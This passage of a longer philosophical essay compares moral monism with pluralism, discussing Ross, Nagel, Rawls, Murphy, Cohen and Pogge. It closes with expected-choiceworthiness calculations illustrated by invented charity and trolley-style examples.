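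### Counting lives with a small cheque

A private person making a small decision can have good reason to calculate. Suppose Anna has £1,000 to give to one of two charities. Her gift would have a one-in-five chance of saving a life at the first and a one-in-500 chance at the second. These figures are invented, but the hundredfold gap matches what Schubert and Caviola say about the best charities and typical ones. Both charities help strangers, she has promised nothing to either, and neither choice would wrong anyone. Kindness gives her a reason to donate but doesn't favour either charity until she asks which one will help more. She should count lives, even though the decision involves only one donor and perhaps one life.

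She may worry, as she did about the lake, that £1,000 is too little to make any difference to a large charity. Suppose the charity buys bed nets in batches of 1,000. A gift that pays for one net will usually not lead to a new order, but it has about a one-in-1,000 chance of completing the sum needed for an order of 1,000 nets. On average, the gift buys one net.

Anna can rely on calculation here partly because the only claims on her are the strangers' claims to help. The choice would be harder if the less effective charity ran the hospice that had nursed her mother. She might then owe it some gratitude and would have to decide how much that gratitude should count against the lives the other charity could save.

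## Should a single moral theory govern every case?

To choose between the hospice and the charity that saves more lives, Anna has to weigh gratitude against rescue. A moral monist thinks one theory should settle this comparison and every other. A moral pluralist thinks there are several basic principles and that no deeper principle determines how to weigh them against each other. Pluralism has long been the majority view. When Ronald Dworkin defended the unity of value in *Justice for Hedgehogs*, he called his thesis unpopular and said that pluralists had dominated English-speaking philosophy for decades.

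### What a single theory offers

Anyone who judges by loyalty at home and by total well-being at work has to explain why the standard changes where it does. A two-level utilitarian can answer that she draws the line wherever it does the most good, and she will move it if officials calculate worse than she assumed. Someone with two independent theories has no reason for the line that both theories support. This is a good argument against switching between whole theories, but it has less force against a moderate pluralist of Wenz's kind, who has no boundary to explain. She does have to explain where her principles come from, but every theory starts from something unexplained, and a utilitarian cannot derive the claim that only well-being matters from anything deeper. One unexplained principle is better than several only if it handles cases equally well, and the case of the surgeon who may not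 kill one patient to save five suggests that the utilitarian principle does not.

A single theory could also settle moral conflicts. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that people who believe in several independent moral laws have no common umpire when those laws conflict, whereas a utilitarian can always appeal to utility. That is true in principle, but to decide about the hospice this way, Anna would have to estimate how much harm results when families forget the people who nursed their dying relatives. Her estimate might be no more reliable than a direct judgement about how much gratitude she owes.

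A list of principles can settle conflicts too, if it comes with an order. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), John Rawls puts equal basic liberties ahead of economic gains, so that no amount of extra wealth can justify taking away some people's right to vote. He calls a view "intuitionism" if it lists principles and leaves us to balance them by intuition. A drawback of strict orderings is that the smallest loss under the higher principle outweighs any gain under the lower one.

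The remaining argument for a single theory is that it leaves less room for special pleading, since an economist can check a utilitarian's estimates but nobody can check a pluralist's weights if she sets them afresh each time. She can remove much of the temptation without reducing her principles to one, by treating her earlier decisions as binding, as judges do. If she let a promise to a stranger give way to 1,000 QALYs last year, a promise to a friend has to give way to 1,000 QALYs this year, unless she can name a relevant difference.

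### Ross's list

W. D. Ross set out the best-known list of basic principles in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed duties of fidelity (keeping promises and being honest), reparation for wrongs we have done, gratitude, justice (which he understood as matching happiness to merit), beneficence, self-improvement, and not harming others. He didn't claim the list was complete. In his view, what we ought to do depends on how these duties balance in each case.

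Ross thought that utilitarians oversimplify our relations with other people. They treat others only as possible beneficiaries, but people are also our friends, creditors, spouses and those we have made promises to, and each of these relations can create a duty. Suppose Anna could produce 1,000 units of good for Ben by keeping her promise to him, or 1,001 for a stranger by breaking it, with every side effect counted. Ross did not think she should break it, though he thought a much greater difference could justify breaking it.

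This explains why conduct changes with scale even though the theory stays the same. At home, we have made promises to most of the people we deal with, accepted favours from them, or harmed them by mistake. A ministry deals with millions of people and has made personal promises to almost none of them, so most of its reasons for acting come from beneficence and justice. All seven duties apply in both places, so Anna's promise to Ben still counts at the budget meeting.

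Ross is much weaker on how much each duty counts. He gives no numerical weights and follows Aristotle in leaving the decision to perception. He also thought the duties were self-evident to a mature mind, much as the axioms of geometry are, which is little help when mature people disagree. Hooker's rule consequentialism gives a single reason for rules that closely resemble Ross's list, while Ross offers none. A follower of Ross can reply that we are more certain that promises bind us than that any theory of this kind is true. That seems right about promises but less convincing about self-improvement, where a reason for including it on the list would help.

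### Nagel on the sources of value

In *The Fragmentation of Value* (1977), Thomas Nagel gives a reason to expect that no single theory will ever replace such lists. He distinguishes five kinds of value:

- obligations to particular people or institutions;
- rights that everyone has, such as the right not to be assaulted;
- utility, the effects on everyone's welfare;
- perfectionist ends, such as scientific discovery or great art, which matter apart from any benefit to individuals;
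- commitment to one's own projects.

Nagel thinks that obligations, such as promises, and concern for overall benefit come from different points of view. Someone who has made a promise sees a situation from her own place in it, while someone who adds up benefits sees herself as only one person among many. Human beings can take both points of view, and he sees no reason why the results should fit on one scale.

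Nagel doesn't conclude that choices between them are arbitrary. People can make good decisions without a complete theory, as they do in medicine and law, and he thinks it is a mistake to ignore a consideration because it won't fit into a system. He also rejects the comparison with physics that the forum contributor relied on. Physicists made progress by leaving out whatever depends on a particular point of view, but we can't do that in ethics, where it matters that Anna's promise is her own. He thinks a general theory of how to decide what to do would be like a general theory of how to decide what to believe, which nobody expects to find.

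This is a reason to doubt that ethics must have one foundation, but it doesn't show that ethics has several. Sight and touch are also different ways of perceiving the world, and we still combine them into one account of where the table is. Dworkin thought that apparent conflicts between values often disappear once we understand the values properly. Perhaps loyalty, properly understood, never required Anna to favour Ben at the patients' expense. This reply works well for favouritism, but it is too convenient for the promise, which was clear and which she would still be breaking.

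Even if Nagel is right that there are several kinds of value, they don't divide by scale. A minister, much like a friend, has obligations, faces people with rights and affects their welfare. Only commitment to one's own projects, the last of Nagel's kinds, doesn't apply to a ministry, which has no life of its own to lead. This agrees with Nagel's view of public life, in which the same two concerns, with outcomes and with how one acts, apply to officials and friends but produce different duties.

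### Special principles for institutions

The dispute closest to switching theories by scale is about whether the same basic principles apply to institutions and individuals. In *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, Farrelly (2005) defines dualism as the view that designing institutions and conducting one's own life require two different kinds of principle at the most basic level. Rawls is its most influential supporter.

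Rawls's principles of justice apply to what he calls the basic structure of society, meaning the constitution, the law of property, the organisation of the economy and the family, taken together as one system. Everyone must have equal basic liberties. Inequalities in income and position are acceptable only if there is fair equality of opportunity and if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible, a requirement Rawls calls the difference principle. Individuals have other duties. They must support just institutions, do their part in arrangements whose benefits they have accepted, help people in serious need and avoid causing harm. A shopper doesn't have to ask which purchase would do the most for the worst off. In *Justice, Institutions, and Luck*, a review of a book by Kok-Chor Tan, Halliday (2013) quotes Rawls's warning that the two sets of principles "must not be confused".

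Rawls rejected utilitarianism for large matters. He thought that utilitarians wrongly treat a whole society like one person, who may accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. In *Justice As Fairness*, he also distinguishes the two theories by scope. People usually apply the principle of utility to everything from single acts to the law of nations, but he wrote his principles only for the basic structure of society. That scope doesn't depend on the number of people involved. A church may have more members than some countries have citizens, but Rawls would not require it to distribute its posts by the difference principle.

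Rawls had two main reasons for singling out the basic structure. It deeply affects people's prospects from birth, before they have made any choices. It also does a job that individuals cannot. Even if every sale and inheritance in a country is fair, a few families may own nearly everything after three generations. No buyer or seller could have foreseen this or prevented it by bargaining more scrupulously. A tax system can make the necessary corrections while individuals follow rules simple enough to live by.

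Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, accepts that this arrangement is convenient because it makes justice less of a burden for each person, but he denies that this shows institutions need basic principles of their own. If we care about tax law because of what it does for the poor, we already have a reason to help the poor that doesn't depend on tax law. Murphy calls his view monism. It concerns how widely principles apply, not how many there are, so Ross could accept it. Someone with seven basic duties is a monist in Murphy's sense as long as none of them applies only to governments.

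Murphy's argument is most persuasive where institutions are unjust. In an invented example, a rich woman in a country with a bad tax system has £10,000 to give. Giving it to a reform campaign would create a one-in-10,000 chance of a law worth £50 million to the poorest, an expected benefit of £5,000. Giving it to them directly would bring them the full £10,000. If her duty of justice is only to support just institutions, that duty favours the campaign. Murphy thinks she should use whatever means works best, which here is the direct gift. Rawls's defenders can say that she also has a duty to help people in need, which will lead her to make the gift. But then she has two unconnected reasons to relieve the same poverty, and it is natural to suspect that there is only one.

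Murphy still has to show what such a principle would require of a person in everyday life. *Monism, dualism, and supervenience* compares him with Nagel and argues that Murphy doesn't explain how principles of justice can apply to individuals, while Nagel, who emphasises sovereignty, doesn't explain why they shouldn't. The difference principle is especially hard for an individual to follow, since nobody knows how buying one loaf instead of another affects the worst-off group.

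### The surgeon who wants more money

The philosopher G. A. Cohen found a personal choice to which the difference principle plainly does seem to apply. Suppose a talented woman can work as a surgeon, which adds £200,000 a year to what her society produces, or in a pleasant desk job, which adds £80,000. She would be content with £60,000 in the desk job but will operate only for £120,000. Whatever she doesn't take goes to the poorest. (The example follows the pattern of one of Cohen's, with invented figures.)

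| Arrangement | Her pay | Left for the poorest |
|---|---|---|
| Desk job | £60,000 | £20,000 |
| Surgery, at the pay she demands | £120,000 | £80,000 |
| Surgery, at the same pay as the desk job | £60,000 | £140,000 |

If a government cannot force a surgeon to operate, it should pay her £120,000, because the poorest then get £80,000 instead of £20,000. The difference principle therefore seems to justify the inequality. Cohen replies that the higher pay is necessary only because she insists on it. Rawls's ideal in *A Theory of Justice* is a society in which everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do. If she accepts the difference principle, she can't defend her demand by saying that the poorest need her to be rich, since they would get £140,000 if she dropped it.

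Cohen compares the argument for high pay with a kidnapper's. Children should be with their parents, the kidnapper won't return this child unless the parents pay, and so they should pay. That may be sound advice from a police officer, but the kidnapper can't use it to justify what he is doing. Cohen isn't saying that well-paid surgeons are as bad as kidnappers. He allows extra pay for unusually hard work and lets people favour their own interests to a reasonable degree. With those allowances the surgeon might fairly ask for £75,000, but double the pay is harder to defend.

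Rawls's defenders answer that the difference principle applies to the basic structure, which doesn't include her salary negotiation. Cohen asks what the basic structure does include. If it includes only coercive laws, the restriction seems arbitrary, because Rawls singled out the basic structure for its deep effects, and customs can have deep effects too. A country with perfectly equal laws can still leave women worse off if families expect daughters to clean while sons study. If the basic structure includes anything with deep effects, it includes family habits and the expectations of talented people, so justice applies to personal choices.

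This is a strong objection to any sharp line between institutions and persons, since institutions consist largely of what people habitually do. It supports a weaker conclusion about what the surgeon must do. MacLeod (2012) thinks in *The Domain of Distributive Justice* that Cohen and Rawls are closer than they seem and differ mainly over personal choices like the surgeon's. Even about her choice, one can agree with Cohen that justice is a reason for her to accept less without agreeing that it outweighs everything else she cares about.

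### Dividing the labour

Samuel Scheffler thinks Cohen mistakes the purpose of the restriction. In *Is the Basic Structure Basic?* (Scheffler 2006), he denies that giving institutions the main responsibility for justice means little redistribution or unrestrained selfishness. In a symposium with Munoz-Dardé, he describes the division of moral labour between institutions and individuals as a way to accommodate diverse values. Equality matters, and so do friendship, loyalty and work that one loves. We cannot easily pursue all of these in every act, but we can ask institutions to secure a fair distribution and then give people more freedom to pursue the others.

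Scheffler's view is a form of pluralism, and it gives a better reason for dividing tasks than people who switch theories between scales usually have. It also depends on institutions doing their part. As Murphy would expect, if the tax system leaves people destitute, a man can no longer protect his private life from the claims of the poor by saying that equality is the government's job.

Thomas Pogge, in *Cosmopolitanism*, defends the division against the charge of incoherence. Cohen and Murphy reason that if a goal is worth promoting through institutions, it must be valuable, and that if it is valuable, individuals should promote it too. Pogge rejects both steps. We want criminal courts to punish all the guilty and only the guilty, and they may do this best if defence lawyers try to get their clients acquitted. So we can give one part of a system an aim that has no ultimate importance, and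 not every part has to pursue the aims that do.

His main example is inequality. The tax office knows what people earn, and parliament can change the rates for everyone at once. A customer doesn't know what the baker or the miller earns and can do little to reduce inequality by choosing which bread to buy. So it may be best to design the tax code with inequality in mind and ask people only to vote for it and pay what they owe.

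Murphy could agree with all of this. If institutions and customers should aim at different things because that serves equality best, then the same criterion applies to both and only the method differs, as in two-level utilitarianism. Pogge calls a goal that works indirectly like this a "mastergoal". He argues that this justifies people's attachments for the wrong reason. If justice were the mastergoal, a mother's love for her children would be good only as long as it made the world more just, and if some other arrangement did better, we would have to re-educate mothers. He adds that in a world with as much poverty as ours, the basic rights of children would be better served if rich parents cared much less about their own children.

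Pogge therefore wants impartiality to govern one domain completely and leave people free in others. We already expect this of jurors and referees. A mother judging a school admissions policy as a citizen should not ask whether it favours children of her son's colour, though she may spend her evenings helping him and nobody else's child. An official choosing between contract bids must give her friends' interests no weight.

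It makes more sense to exclude friendship and money completely from a decision than to exclude promises. Anna should leave her affection for Ben out of the budget meeting, but her promise to him is a reason that a fair-minded stranger could recognise.

Steinhoff, in *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'*, argues that Pogge's view fails for much the same reasons as the view that each of us owes everyone equal concern, which Pogge rejects. If a mother may put her own child first when she buys a computer, we need to know why she may not when she votes on the school budget. Pogge can reply that laws bind people who never agreed to them, so those who make laws owe each of these people a justification. That is a good reason, but it applies as much to a vote in a village of 200 as to one in a country of 60 million. Like Nagel's argument about taxes, it depends on the difference between public power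 and private choice, not on the number of people.

Pogge also has an answer to Murphy's example of the rich woman. He thinks that people who help to impose unjust institutions, or who profit from them, owe compensation to the victims even if they can't change the rules. On this view, justice would require her to give to the poor. But she would have this duty as an individual, because of the harm she has helped to cause, and Ross would recognise it as the duty of reparation.

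### Weighing theories by their probability

All these philosophers defend a view about which principles are true, but many people who switch theories by scale aren't sure. For each option, they can multiply the probability of each theory by how good or bad that theory says the option is, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total, just as they would with uncertain medical evidence. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness.

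Suppose Janik gives a probability of 10 percent to utilitarianism and 90 percent to a theory with a constraint against killing. If utilitarianism is true, each life saved is worth 1 unit. If the other theory is true, killing the bystander is worth -100 units, however many people it saves. The number of lives below is after subtracting the bystander's.

| Lives saved | Utilitarianism (10%) | Constraint (90%) | Total | What Janik should do |
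|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.5 | −90 | −89.5 | Refuse |
| 900 | +90 | −90 | 0 | Either |
| 1,000 | +100 | −90 | +10 | Kill |
| 1,000,000 | +100,000 | −90 | +99,910 | Kill |

Janik follows rules when little is at stake and acts like a utilitarian above 900 lives, yet he uses one decision rule throughout. If *p* is the probability of utilitarianism and *C* is the size of the constraint, the change comes at (1 − *p*)*C*/*p* lives. When *C* is 100, that is 100 lives if *p* is 50 percent and 9,900 if *p* is 1 percent. The result looks like a constraint with a fixed weight, but Janik's confidence in each theory explains where the threshold falls.

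This also avoids Callicott's complaint that someone who uses two theories, as Stone recommended, believes a contradiction. Janik doesn't believe both theories but divides his confidence between them, as a forecaster does between rain and sunshine. The verdict also doesn't depend on how we group his acts. On Williams's figures, closing Ben's unit would gain about 1,400 QALYs on balance and break faith with seventeen patients. Let each QALY be worth 1 unit to a utilitarian, and let *C* be the wrong done to each patient if the patients have a claim to continued treatment. With the same probabilities, Anna should close the unit if 0.1 × 1,400 is greater than 0.9 × 17 × *C*, which is true if *C* is less than about nine units. She gets the same answer if she decides patient by patient, with a gain of 82 QALYs each time.

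She has no basis for setting *C* at nine, 100, or a tenth of a unit. A utilitarian who counts each life as 10 units instead of 1 gives the same advice, because multiplying every value by ten changes no ranking. But when Janik adds the theories together, his line falls from 900 lives to 90, and if he counts each life as a tenth of a unit, it rises to 9,000. Neither theory fixes the exchange rate, and the two may have no common unit. Many deontologists would deny that wrongness comes in units. If the constraint is absolute, its weight is infinite, and any probability above zero that it holds is enough to forbid the killing, however many lives are at stake. Very large stakes cause the opposite problem. If an act would save 100 trillion future people, a one-in-a-million probability that utilitarianism is true contributes 100 million units, and the 100-unit constraint barely affects the result.

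One proposal is to rescale the theories so that the differences between options are equally large under each, as a school might adjust the marks of a strict and a generous examiner. If Janik rescales over the two options he faces, the difference between killing and refusing becomes 1 unit under both theories. The constraint then outweighs the case for killing by 0.9 to 0.1 whether he could save five people or a million, so his conduct no longer changes with scale. If he rescales over every choice he might ever face, the stakes matter again, but the threshold for killing depends on which choices he includes.

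Janik could avoid comparing units by following the theory he thinks most probable. He would then never kill the bystander, since he gives the constraint a 90 percent probability. But suppose he notices that the constraint has ten slightly different versions, which disagree about, for example, whether it covers deaths he foresees but doesn't intend, and he gives each version 9 percent. Utilitarianism, at 10 percent, is now his most probable theory, so by this rule he should kill one person to save two.
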